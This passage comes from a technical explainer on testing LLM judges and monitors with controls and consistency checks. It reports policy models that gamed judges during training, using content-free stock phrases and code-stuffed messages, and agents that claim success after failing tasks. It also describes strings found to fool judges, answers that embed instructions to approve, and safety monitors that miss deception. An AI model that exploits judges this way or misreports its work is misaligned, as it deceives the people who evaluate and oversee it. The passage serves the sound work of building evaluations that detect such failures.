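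Researchers can also use controls to choose judges. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) tested candidate judges on 14 anchor items, repeated five times at temperature zero. Only GPT-5 mini failed, and one of its scores had a standard deviation of 1.47 across the repeats. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B got every anchor right with no variation. They cost less than the largest models and became the study's panel.

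### Answers with no content

If a judge grades one answer at a time, the simplest control is an answer that contains nothing to grade. When a training run collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered how badly judges can fail this test, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the response, and had to output YES or NO depending on whether the response matched the reference.

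During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. For 94% of them, it wrote only the same stock opening phrase, and nearly all the other replies were similar phrases. The judge marked about 90% of these replies as correct.

To find out how common the problem was, they chose ten content-free responses, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and generic phrases that announce a solution without giving one. They submitted each response as the answer to 18,252 questions from five benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning, so every acceptance was a false positive. The standard prompt told the judges to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

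| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for any response and benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Ordinary validation did not reveal this problem. On real answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 compared with 0.90. Those answers were attempts to solve the problem, so the comparison did not test how the judge handles responses that make no attempt. The smallest model in the family, Qwen2.5-0.5B, accepted the fewest content-free responses, but its kappa was only 0.10, so like the judge that always declares a tie, it did well on the control but was useless as a judge.

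Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the submitted one, which would make the verdict invalid. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt and gave the judge only the response and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the harder MATH benchmark. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete at best. Removing the question can also make judging harder there, since a judge often needs it to tell whether two differently worded answers agree.

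Asking for written reasoning did not reliably reduce false positives. With reasoning and a majority vote over five samples, Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues sampled 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses, had GPT-4o mini write worked solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. These sentences typically restate the task without solving any of it, so the researchers labelled them all NO. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the original set plus these sentences. The resulting judge's false positive rate was 0.1% on average and 2.9% at worst. The ten test responses were not in the added data, so the judge had not just memorised them. Its kappa with human graders was 0.90, showing that it did not simply reject everything.

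Most of the improvement, however, came from training on the original 160,000 responses. An earlier judge, trained from the same model on only those responses, already had an average rate of 1.1%. The added sentences helped most in the worst case, where they reduced the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

### Retests on newer judges

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) repeated this kind of test with 14 worthless answers on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B (2026) accepted one of them on 1.5% of the problems, another on 0.4% and the rest never. Qwen3.6-35B (2026) accepted one answer, a single symbol, on 84.7% of the problems and each of the others on at most 3.2%. If the test set had left out that symbol, Qwen3.6-35B would have appeared to reject worthless answers almost every time.

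The prompt for both models left out the question, as Zhao and colleagues advise for mathematics, but this did not protect Qwen3.6-35B. Passing other controls does not guarantee protection either. A differently compressed version of Qwen3.6-35B was one of the judges that showed no preference on Usami and colleagues' 102 clones. Comparing two answers is a different task from checking one answer against a reference, so each needs its own controls.

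Acceptance rates also vary with the prompt and the test problems. Qwen2.5-7B accepted one stock phrase on 86% of the problems Lyu and colleagues used. Zhao and colleagues had measured 24% for the same model and phrase on MATH with the question in the prompt, and 12% without it.

Training a model specifically to check answers can make it more likely to accept a non-answer. Lyu and colleagues compared a small verifier with the model it was trained from. The verifier was more accurate on real answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a single symbol as the answer to 63% of the problems, compared with 13% for the original model. Another small verifier, xVerify-0.5B, accepted each of the 14 answers on at most 0.4% of the problems. Developers therefore can't rely on a judge's accuracy or specialised training to tell whether it will reject such answers.

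A fixed list of worthless answers can only reveal weaknesses that someone has thought of. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. One of them searched each judge's own likely outputs for strings that would make it approve a wrong answer. The search found strings with false positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Gupta and Joshi treat these rates as an upper bound, because more realistic additions to an answer had much lower rates.

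### Inputs outside the judge's experience

Real pipelines also produce inputs that have some value but that the judge cannot assess, such as an answer that stops halfway because the model that wrote it ran out of tokens. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes a verifier that supplied the missing content of truncated answers in its own explanation and then approved the result.

Sometimes the pipeline itself cuts the judge's input. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), a judge scores AI agents' work on scientific tasks from a condensed record of what they did. The pipeline cuts each message to at most 1,200 characters. If the record is still longer than 40,000 characters, the pipeline keeps only the first and last 20,000. A record of 100,000 characters therefore loses 60%, and an error in the missing part cannot affect the score. Such limits may be unavoidable, but the pipeline should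 store how much it removed from each item so that people can tell which scores are based on incomplete records.

Reference answers can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite estimates that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of graded reasoning steps. If a judge faithfully compares an answer with a wrong reference, its judgment is valid but its verdict is wrong. This suggests a useful control, replacing the reference with a deliberately wrong one and submitting the answer that used to be correct. A judge that compares the answer with the reference must change its verdict, while one that has solved the question itself may not.

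Adding a reference can also change how a judge handles ties. In a small experiment on 32 of their code problems, Usami and colleagues showed the judge a third program as a reference. Qwen3.8's success rate at rejecting faulty programs rose from 92.2% to 98.4%, but the rate at which it declared a tie between equivalent programs fell from 100% to 85.9%. The results for gpt-oss-120b did not change. Anyone who adds a reference to an existing prompt should therefore run the controls again.

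Giving a judge more information does not always make an input assessable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges can spot AI agents that report success after failing a task. It scored judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random real success, so 0.5 is guessing. No judge exceeded 0.65 on one benchmark of customer-service tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.640 there, and 0.632 when it was also given the full specification of each task, which the agent had not seen.

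Unfamiliar formats can have a similar effect. In a training run described in *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, and the judge began to approve failed attempts. The developers solved the problem by adding a separate check of the message's style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which uses 6,642 human labels, reports that the accuracy of safety judges falls close to chance when the outputs differ from those used to validate the judges. Some answers also contain text meant to redirect the judge, so a control set should include a worthless answer with an instruction to approve it.

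Controls can go out of date too. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. A control set built from the wrong answers of earlier, weaker models would not have revealed this gap, so developers should add wrong answers from each new model they evaluate.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

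Controls show how a judge behaves on chosen items. They can't tell the pipeline that the item it is about to grade is unlike anything the judge has handled before. Detectors for such inputs usually measure one of three things:

- **Perplexity** is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict. It is exp(−(1/n) Σ log p), where p is the probability the model gave to each of the n tokens.
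- **Embedding distance** measures how far the model's internal representation of the text lies from those of familiar texts.
- **Ensemble disagreement** is the spread between the scores of several models trained for the same task.

The most informative test of these methods concerns safety monitors, which flag harmful conversations, and not judges of quality. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained monitors on a deliberately narrow set of conversations. They then tested them on seven kinds of misbehaviour that the training data did not contain, such as lying about a failed software call. For embedding distance, they used the Mahalanobis distance:

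D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here h is the vector of the monitor's internal activations for a conversation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of these vectors over safe training conversations. Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the safe training conversations vary little.

Feng and colleagues set each threshold so that the system flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations. They also measured how often it flagged harmless conversations that they had translated into Swahili, a language absent from the training data for the detectors. The results are for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B:

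| System | Unfamiliar misbehaviour caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble of five monitors | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Monitor and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Monitor and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Monitor and both detectors | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Monitor and Mahalanobis distance, with 20 Swahili examples added | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The detectors improved the catch rate by at most seven percentage points, and more than half of the misbehaviour still went undetected. Much of the gain came from jailbreaks, where the rate rose from 46.3% to 70.0%. On insecure code and deception about software calls, every system caught less than 20%. Perplexity does badly on such cases because it averages over the whole conversation, so a few suspicious tokens among hundreds of ordinary ones have little effect on the score. The ensemble failed because its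 five members nearly always gave similar scores.

When a safety monitor flags a harmless conversation in Swahili, that is a false alarm. But if nobody has tested a quality judge in Swahili, a warning that an answer is unfamiliar is correct, however good the answer is. The developer should then run clones and positive controls in Swahili. If the judge passes, the developer can add some examples to the detector's data. In Feng and colleagues' test, adding 20 examples removed most of the flags without lowering the catch rate.

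Ensemble disagreement is better known from work on reward models, which are trained to output a score instead of writing a verdict. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) defines it as the standard deviation of the scores from several reward models that differ only in their training data or random seed. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that ten identically trained reward models disagree about the same responses.

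Detectors based on distance and disagreement can give opposite results. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measured both on responses from models trained under increasingly cautious settings. As the settings became more cautious, the responses moved closer to the reward model's training data, but the reward models disagreed about them more. A detector based on distance would have rated the most cautious model's responses the safest to score, while one based on disagreement would have rated them the least safe. A developer who can run only one of these detectors should first check it on inputs that the judge is known to handle badly.

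A developer who uses several judges can also compare their verdicts without knowing which are right. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows how the pattern of agreement between judges limits how accurate they can be. Suppose two judges mark the same 100 answers as correct or incorrect and disagree on 30. One of them must be wrong each time, so at least one judge has made 15 or more errors and fails a 90% accuracy requirement.

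Such an alarm is never false, but it does not show which judge is faulty, and it does not go off when the judges make the same mistake. For example, two judges that both accept a blank answer agree with each other, so the pipeline still needs blank answers among its controls.

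## Consistency checks: repeat, swap, reword, compare with the reasons

Unlike control inputs, consistency checks don't require anyone to know the right outcome in advance, so a developer can run them on the real items. In three of the checks, the developer gets a second verdict after changing something that should make no difference. The fourth compares a verdict with the reasons the judge gave for it.

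| Check | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Only the run | The answers, their order and the instruction |
| Swap | The order of the two answers | The answers and the instruction |
| Reword | The wording of the instruction | The answers, their order and what the instruction asks for |
| Reasons | Nothing | Everything, because the check compares parts of a single reply |

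The repeat check should come first because the swap and reword checks also involve new runs. A judge that often changes its verdict on identical prompts will also change it in those checks, even if order and wording have no effect.

### Repeating the prompt

*The Coin Flip Judge?* had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times each, at temperature 1. For each pair, the flip rate is the share of trials that differ from the judge's most common verdict:

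flip rate = 1 − max(n(A), n(B), n(tie)) / N

If A wins 43 of 50 trials, the flip rate is 14%. Two runs on that pair would disagree more often, about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), because either run can be the exception.

The mean flip rate across both judges was 13.6%, but most of the flips came from a minority of the pairs. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while 8 of the 29 pairs had rates above 20%. The highest rate was 56%. Rates above 50% are possible because a judge can also declare a tie.

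These rates are probably high partly because the study deliberately used closely matched pairs, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The script also randomised the order of the answers from trial to trial, so some flips may come from position rather than chance. Keeping the order fixed in a repeat check avoids this problem.

Taking a majority vote over several runs reduces the noise. A single run matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. It took 3 votes on average to match that majority 90% of the time, and 11 to match it 95% of the time. But the 15 pairs with flip rates of at least 10% needed 15 votes to reach 90%, and 50 votes were not enough to reach 95%.

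Under the binomial distribution, if a judge favours A in 90% of runs, a majority of three votes goes to A 97% of the time. If it favours A in only 55% of runs, a majority of 11 votes goes to A just 63% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 270 votes. A reliable majority therefore takes few votes when a single run would usually give the same answer, but far more on the closest pairs.

Voting over repeated runs recovers only the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. *The Coin Flip Judge?* estimates that one run of a 100-question benchmark contains about 14 "incorrect" outcomes, where "incorrect" means different from the judge's majority verdict.

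Setting the temperature to zero lowered the mean flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though GPT-4.1-mini still split evenly on its worst pair. The remaining flips probably come from how the provider batches requests and rounds numbers. Updates to the serving software can have a much larger effect. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge locally at temperature zero. In the first set of runs, it gave matching verdicts on all 151 pairs of identical prompts. Two months later, on a newer version of the inference engine, it repeated only 289 of its 400 earlier verdicts. Developers should therefore rerun the repeat check after every software update.

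Caching can make a judge look perfectly repeatable, because a repeated request returns the stored reply to the first. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers in about 541,000 judgments and turned caching off for their repeat runs.

Even a genuine pass on the repeat check applies only to the prompt tested. As *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out, agreement between repeated samples at one prompt measures decoding noise. Checking whether the verdict holds under a different phrasing requires rewording the prompt.

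### Swapping the answers

If two answers are equally good, the right verdict is a tie in both orders. Usami and colleagues wrote 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements on a checklist, and gave each pair to three judges in both orders. Each pair can produce one of four patterns:

| Judge | Same answer wins twice | Same position wins twice | A winner in one order, a tie in the other | Two ties | Calls that named a winner |
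|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 25.8% |

The last column is the false preference rate, and the other columns account for it exactly:

false preference rate = stable content choices + same-position choices + ½ × one-sided commitments

Each term on the right is a share of the pairs. In the first two patterns, both calls name a winner, so these patterns count in full. In a one-sided commitment, only one of the two calls names a winner, so it counts half. For Qwen2.5-32B, this gives (0 + 5 + 10.5)/60, or 25.8%.

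Llama-3.1-8B named a winner in all 120 calls, and on 58 of the 60 pairs it chose the same position in both orders. Its verdicts on those pairs did not depend on the answers, much as in the forced reads described earlier. But when one answer met five more requirements than the other, it chose the better answer every time. It could evidently read the answers, and it fell back on position when it found no difference and did not declare a tie. The swap check therefore invalidates the verdicts on those 58 pairs, but it does not show that the judge never assesses answers.

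Qwen2.5-14B had nearly the same false preference rate, and it picked the same answer in both orders on 27 of 59 pairs. Those choices could reflect real preferences, since the checklist does not cover everything and one answer in a pair may have been slightly better written. They could also be chance, since a judge that tossed a coin for each call would pick the same answer twice on about half the pairs. A single swap can't distinguish these explanations. Several repeats in each order at a temperature above zero could, because a coin-tossing judge would also change its verdict between runs in the same order.

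A stricter prompt removed all of Qwen2.5-32B's false preferences but also led it to declare ties where one answer was better, as on the RewardBench 2 tasks. It chose an answer that met one extra requirement only 50% of the time, down from 94%.

Judges tend to flip more often on harder items. Norman and colleagues ran 16 of their judges in both orders on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. The median share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from about 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. The share rose from 7.7% to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench. A swap test on easy items can therefore make a judge look much steadier than it will be in use.

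### Rewording the instruction

A rewording check needs two instructions with the same meaning. In the benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, for example, the judge must decide whether a statement is "factually correct" under one template and whether it is "accurate" under another, answering YES or NO in both cases. The benchmark has 880 items in four tasks: checking facts, rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses.

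The judge assesses each item four times, twice with each of two wordings. This yields two agreement rates, one between different wordings and one between identical prompts. The benchmark's measure is the difference:

ΔJSS = agreement across wordings − agreement with itself

JSS stands for Judge Sensitivity Score. When judging coherence, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with itself on 99.8% of identical prompts and 79.2% of reworded ones. Its ΔJSS is therefore −0.206, meaning that rewording lowered agreement by about 21 percentage points beyond the noise from repeating the same prompt.

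Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges from eight vendors, nearly all at temperature zero. These are the averages:

| Task | Judges included | Mean ΔJSS | Clearly larger than 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factual accuracy | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | −0.045 | No |
| Relevance | 24 | −0.034 | No |

They had chosen 0.02 as the smallest loss that matters in practice. Seven of the judges came from one vendor, and models from the same vendor share training data and methods, so the test in the last column treats judges from the same vendor as related evidence. If it had treated all the judges as independent, all four tasks would have passed. A "No" means the evidence is too weak to establish a loss above 0.02, not that the loss is smaller.

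#### Why a noisy judge looks stable

The averages leave out every combination of judge and task with a self-agreement below 0.90, because subtracting the noise can hide the effect of the wording. Suppose that, on one item, the judge gives verdict k with probability p(k) under the first wording and q(k) under the second. The expected agreement across wordings is Σ p(k)q(k). The expected agreement with itself, averaged over both wordings, is ½ Σ (p(k)² + q(k)²). Subtracting gives

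ΔJSS = −½ Σ (p(k) − q(k))²

A reversed verdict therefore changes the measure most when the judge is certain under each wording. If it always answers YES to the first and NO to the second, ΔJSS is −1. If it answers YES with a probability of 0.7 to the first and 0.3 to the second, the more likely verdict still reverses. But self-agreement is 0.58 and agreement across wordings is 0.42, so ΔJSS is −0.16.

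On coherence, one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating only 63.0% of the time when the prompt was repeated exactly and 62.8% of the time when it was reworded. Its ΔJSS of −0.002 was apparently the most stable result on that task, but its ratings already varied so much between runs that rewording could do little to lower agreement further.

The same thing happened when Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through the agent harness mentioned earlier. Its ΔJSS on coherence shrank from −0.206 to −0.124 because its self-agreement fell more than its agreement across wordings. Across the four tasks, its apparent sensitivity shrank by 40% to 86%, although the judge had become less consistent in every respect.

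The 0.90 limit excluded 11 of 98 combinations, six of them on coherence. Bellibatlu and colleagues adopted the limit as a convention after a pilot in which a wrong decoding setting had lowered self-agreement to 0.864 and hidden the whole effect. Because the limit applies to a quantity that is part of ΔJSS, it could bias the averages. Adding the excluded results back reduces the average loss to 0.158 on coherence and increases it to 0.039 on relevance, but does not change the conclusions.

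#### Reading the size of the effect

Much of the result on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which allows more ways to disagree than two labels do. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the mean ΔJSS shrank to −0.074. Most changes on the full scale were also small. Gemma 4 31B gave the same rating under both wordings for 84.8% of the summaries, but its agreement was 0.941 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

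Conversely, a scale with two labels can hide inconsistency, because a judge that moves from a confident YES to a hesitant one still counts as consistent. The small losses on relevance therefore do not prove that judges are steadier at that task. Model size does not predict consistency. On relevance, the values for the 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen3 were −0.032, −0.004 and −0.036.

A rewording check can make a sound judge look inconsistent if the prompts differ in meaning. An earlier version of the benchmark included an instruction that asked whether a response contained errors, which reversed the meanings of YES and NO. A judge that answered both the original and the reworded instruction correctly was therefore counted as inconsistent. The flip rate was nearly the same for every judge, which showed that the template was at fault. Zhao and colleagues, in their study of answers decorated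 with citations, tried a prompt that required a tie whenever two final answers matched, and Claude then declared a tie on every pair. That prompt changed the rule for deciding, so a flip between it and a normal prompt would not show that the judge was unstable.

Nobody has independently checked that the two instructions in each of the current benchmark's 40 pairs require exactly the same judgment. Malformed replies can also distort the measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ΔJSS of −0.158 on relevance, but it broke the format much more often under one wording than the other, so this figure is poor evidence about its judgments.

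#### An alternative based on test theory

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, separate sensitivity to the prompt from unreliability in another way. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates a student's ability and the properties of each exam question at the same time. Here, the evaluated text takes the place of the student and each version of the prompt takes the place of a question. The model gives text j a hidden quality θ(j) and estimates the probability that it receives a rating of at least k:

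P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ(j) − β(k))))

Each version of the prompt has its own thresholds β(k) and its own α, which describes how sharply that version separates good texts from bad ones, but all versions share the same θ(j). Choi and colleagues use the original prompt and three variants, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms.

They then compute two numbers. The first, C(V), measures how much the spread of quality within each rating differs between prompt versions, and should be below 0.1. The second, ρ, is the share of variation in estimated quality that comes from differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates, and should be above 0.7.

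When rating the coherence of news summaries, GPT-4o had a ρ of 0.94 but a C(V) of 0.29, which suggests the prompt was the problem. When rating whether summaries were factually consistent with their source, Gemini 2.5 had a good C(V) of 0.07 but a ρ of only 0.55. It would have passed a check that only varied the prompt, even though its ratings did little to distinguish the summaries. The method needs many ratings and a statistical model, so it is better suited to choosing a judge than to routine monitoring.

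### Comparing the verdict with the reasons

A judge that scores several criteria and then gives an overall verdict provides material for another check. If its overall verdicts have little to do with its own scores, something else is deciding them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. In one reply, the judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then declared an overall result. Feuer and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the overall score o(i) from the five criterion scores f(i,j):

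o(i) = β(0) + Σ β(j) f(i,j) + error

They also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, and used whichever fitted better. R² is the share of the variation in overall scores that the formula explains, so 1 − R² is the unexplained share. The table's last column gives the average share of criterion scores that the software failed to extract.

| Judge | Unexplained, without reasoning | Unexplained, with reasoning | Failed extractions |
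|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | – | 0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% | – | 8.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.0–60.6% | 51.9% | 0.8–5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87.4–90.5% | 70.8% | 13.5–16.7% |

DeepSeek-R1-32B may have mostly ignored its own assessment, but failed score extraction could also explain the mismatch. The pipeline recorded "no preference" whenever it couldn't extract a score, and the judge with the most failures also has the largest unexplained share. If the pipeline lost a criterion score but kept the overall verdict, the two would no longer match. Extraction failures could also make a judge look more consistent than it was, since a reply that failed completely would be recorded as six matching ties.

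The other possible cause is the prompt, which included an instruction to consider how much each criterion matters for the particular question. A judge following this instruction would give correctness more weight on a mathematics problem than on a poem. The formula uses one set of weights for all questions, so it would count some of this sensible variation as unexplained. The percentages are therefore not rates of invalid judgments, but the large gap between the judges is still a good reason to read DeepSeek's replies.

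A high R² does not prove careful judgment either. The average correlation between scores was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, as you would expect from a judge that picks a winner first and then favours it on every criterion. Asking for each criterion in a separate call makes it harder for the judge to do this. When Feuer and colleagues tried it, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

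Feuer and colleagues also measured internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is high when a judge's scores on different questions rise and fall together. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* argues that a judge with a higher alpha is not necessarily more accurate, because clustered errors can raise alpha. For example, a judge that wrongly favours the same model on every question would look very consistent.

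#### When the explanations hardly change

Written explanations can reveal a judge that gives nearly the same verdict to everything. Mohammadi built 400 records of a customer-support agent at work. In 100, the agent followed the procedure correctly, and the other 300 each contained one inserted fault. A judge built on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 397 as faulty and wrote only 15 distinct explanations.

Its recall, the share of faulty records it flagged, was 99.0%. To test whether this reflected any detection, Mohammadi compared each faulty record with the correct record from which it came:

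paired discrimination = share of faulty records flagged − share of their originals flagged

The result was −0.012, so inserting a fault made the judge no more likely to object.

Counting distinct explanations is an easy way to find such a judge, but a judge that repeats itself may still be using some of what it reads. This judge also had to identify which step had gone wrong, and it named the right one for 222 of the 297 faults it flagged. Its choice of step depended on the record's content, even though its decision to flag the record did not. A developer may need to assess each field of a judge's output separately.

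Varied and detailed explanations can be just as misleading. A 14B judge that checked every step found all 200 faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged and raised no false alarms on the correct records. But it missed 41 of 50 faults in which the reply contained an invented statement. According to a keyword count, its explanations discussed the reply in 39 of those 41 cases, and in 11 they mentioned the invented statement and accepted it. In one case, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge went through all six steps, called them correct and reported no fault with 0.92 confidence.

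Repeating the judgment did not help much. With three samples per record and a majority vote, the judge missed 42 of the 50, and for 32 of those, none of the samples contained an objection. This judge had plainly read the records, so the misses are better described as wrong verdicts than invalid ones. They show that a judge can discuss a statement in its explanation without comparing it with the evidence.

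### Stable judges that do not judge

A judge that answers YES to every question agrees with itself perfectly, on repeated and reworded prompts alike. One simple safeguard is to measure how varied its verdicts are, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

Here p(k) is the share of items that received verdict k. Entropy is 0 bits if the judge always gives the same verdict, and 1 bit if it divides its verdicts evenly between two. The lowest value Bellibatlu and colleagues found was 0.881 bits, for Magistral Small on preference, which corresponds to about a 70/30 split. On coherence, every judge used at least four of the five ratings. So none of the 25 judges was consistent because it repeated one label.

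High entropy doesn't prove that a judge is assessing the answers, because coin tosses have high entropy too. The table considers four imaginary judges that compare pairs of answers without assessing their quality:

| How the judge decides | Repeat | Swap | Reword | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always declares a tie | Passes | Passes | Passes | Zero |
| Always picks the first answer | Passes | Fails | Passes | Zero |
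| Tosses a coin | Fails | Fails | ΔJSS near zero, but self-agreement too low to interpret it | High |
| Always picks the longer answer | Passes | Passes | Passes | High |

A judge that always picks the longer answer can pass all of these consistency checks, so the developer also needs to measure accuracy on items with known labels. Those labels may also favor longer answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues built their preference task from human votes in which people chose the longer response about 70% of the time. They balanced the selected items so that a judge following length alone would be right 50.8% of the time.

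Accuracy also needs a baseline, such as the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy a judge would get by always giving the most common label. On relevance, this rate was 50%, and all 25 judges scored above 70%. On coherence, where the most common label was 4, the rate was 34.8%. The best judge reached 45.2%, and only six exceeded 40%. Coherence, which had the least stable verdicts, was also the task on which accuracy gave the weakest evidence of judgment.

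Cohen's kappa is a common alternative. If p(o) is the observed agreement and p(e) the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e))

Norman and colleagues recommend kappa as the main figure because raw agreement with human labels on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Chance agreement alone does not explain the gap. If the three labels were equally common, p(e) would be one third, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77, but its kappa was 0.51. Raw agreement leaves out the pairs that humans called ties, and kappa probably includes them, so part of the gap reflects how judges handle ties.

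Kappa can also understate agreement when one label dominates. Suppose one rater prefers the plain answer in all 50 pairs and another prefers it in 49. They agree on 98% of the pairs, but the agreement expected by chance is also 98%, so kappa is zero. Zhao and colleagues left kappa out of their main results for this reason. Reporting raw agreement and the distribution of labels alongside kappa helps readers see whether a low kappa reflects frequent disagreement or a dominant label.

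#### High repeatability with strong position bias

Real judges can also be repeatable and strongly biased at once. Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins when every pair appears in both orders. Of the 16 judges that took both tests, two combined a repeatability above 0.95 with a position bias above 0.10:

| Judge | Repeatability on MT-Bench | Position bias | Kappa on JudgeBench |
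|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.578 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study and also the most biased towards one position. A developer who ran only the repeat check would have ranked it first. Norman and colleagues advise running at least three repeats at temperature zero and treating any repeatability above 0.95 as a reason to check for position bias before relying on the judge.

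They call such judges reliable but not valid, meaning that the scores do not measure quality well. This fault is broader than a failure to judge, since a judge can assess the answers and still score them poorly. Qwen 3 8B agreed with human preferences on 81% of the MT-Bench pairs that people had not called ties, so it must often have responded to the answers' content. Both judges date from early 2025, and several newer ones did much better. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a position bias of 0.004. The study turned off the built-in reasoning of several models, which may have affected their results.

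#### Flips on close calls

A judge can also fail a consistency check while doing its job. If two answers are almost equally good and the prompt discourages ties, a careful judge may choose differently from one run to the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale, while repeated scores for the same answer typically varied by about 0.6 points. With differences that small, a judge that was really comparing the answers would still flip often.

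The study also splits its pairs into hard ones, with a flip rate of at least 10%, and easy ones. The mean flip rate was 23.6% for hard pairs and 2.9% for easy pairs, but this does not show that difficulty causes flips, because the pairs were sorted by flip rate. Testing that requires a separate measure of how close the answers are, like the checklist Usami and colleagues used.

Before rejecting a judge, a developer should check whether it flips on pairs with an obvious winner. A flip on a close pair mainly casts doubt on the winner recorded for that pair.

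## Confidence thresholds and abstention

A judge that flips on a close pair may have compared the answers and found little to choose between them. A pipeline can avoid recording such verdicts by keeping only those that the judge gives with high confidence, a practice called selective evaluation. If f(x) is the judge's verdict on item x, c(x) its confidence and λ a threshold, the rule is:

record f(x) if c(x) ≥ λ, otherwise abstain or escalate

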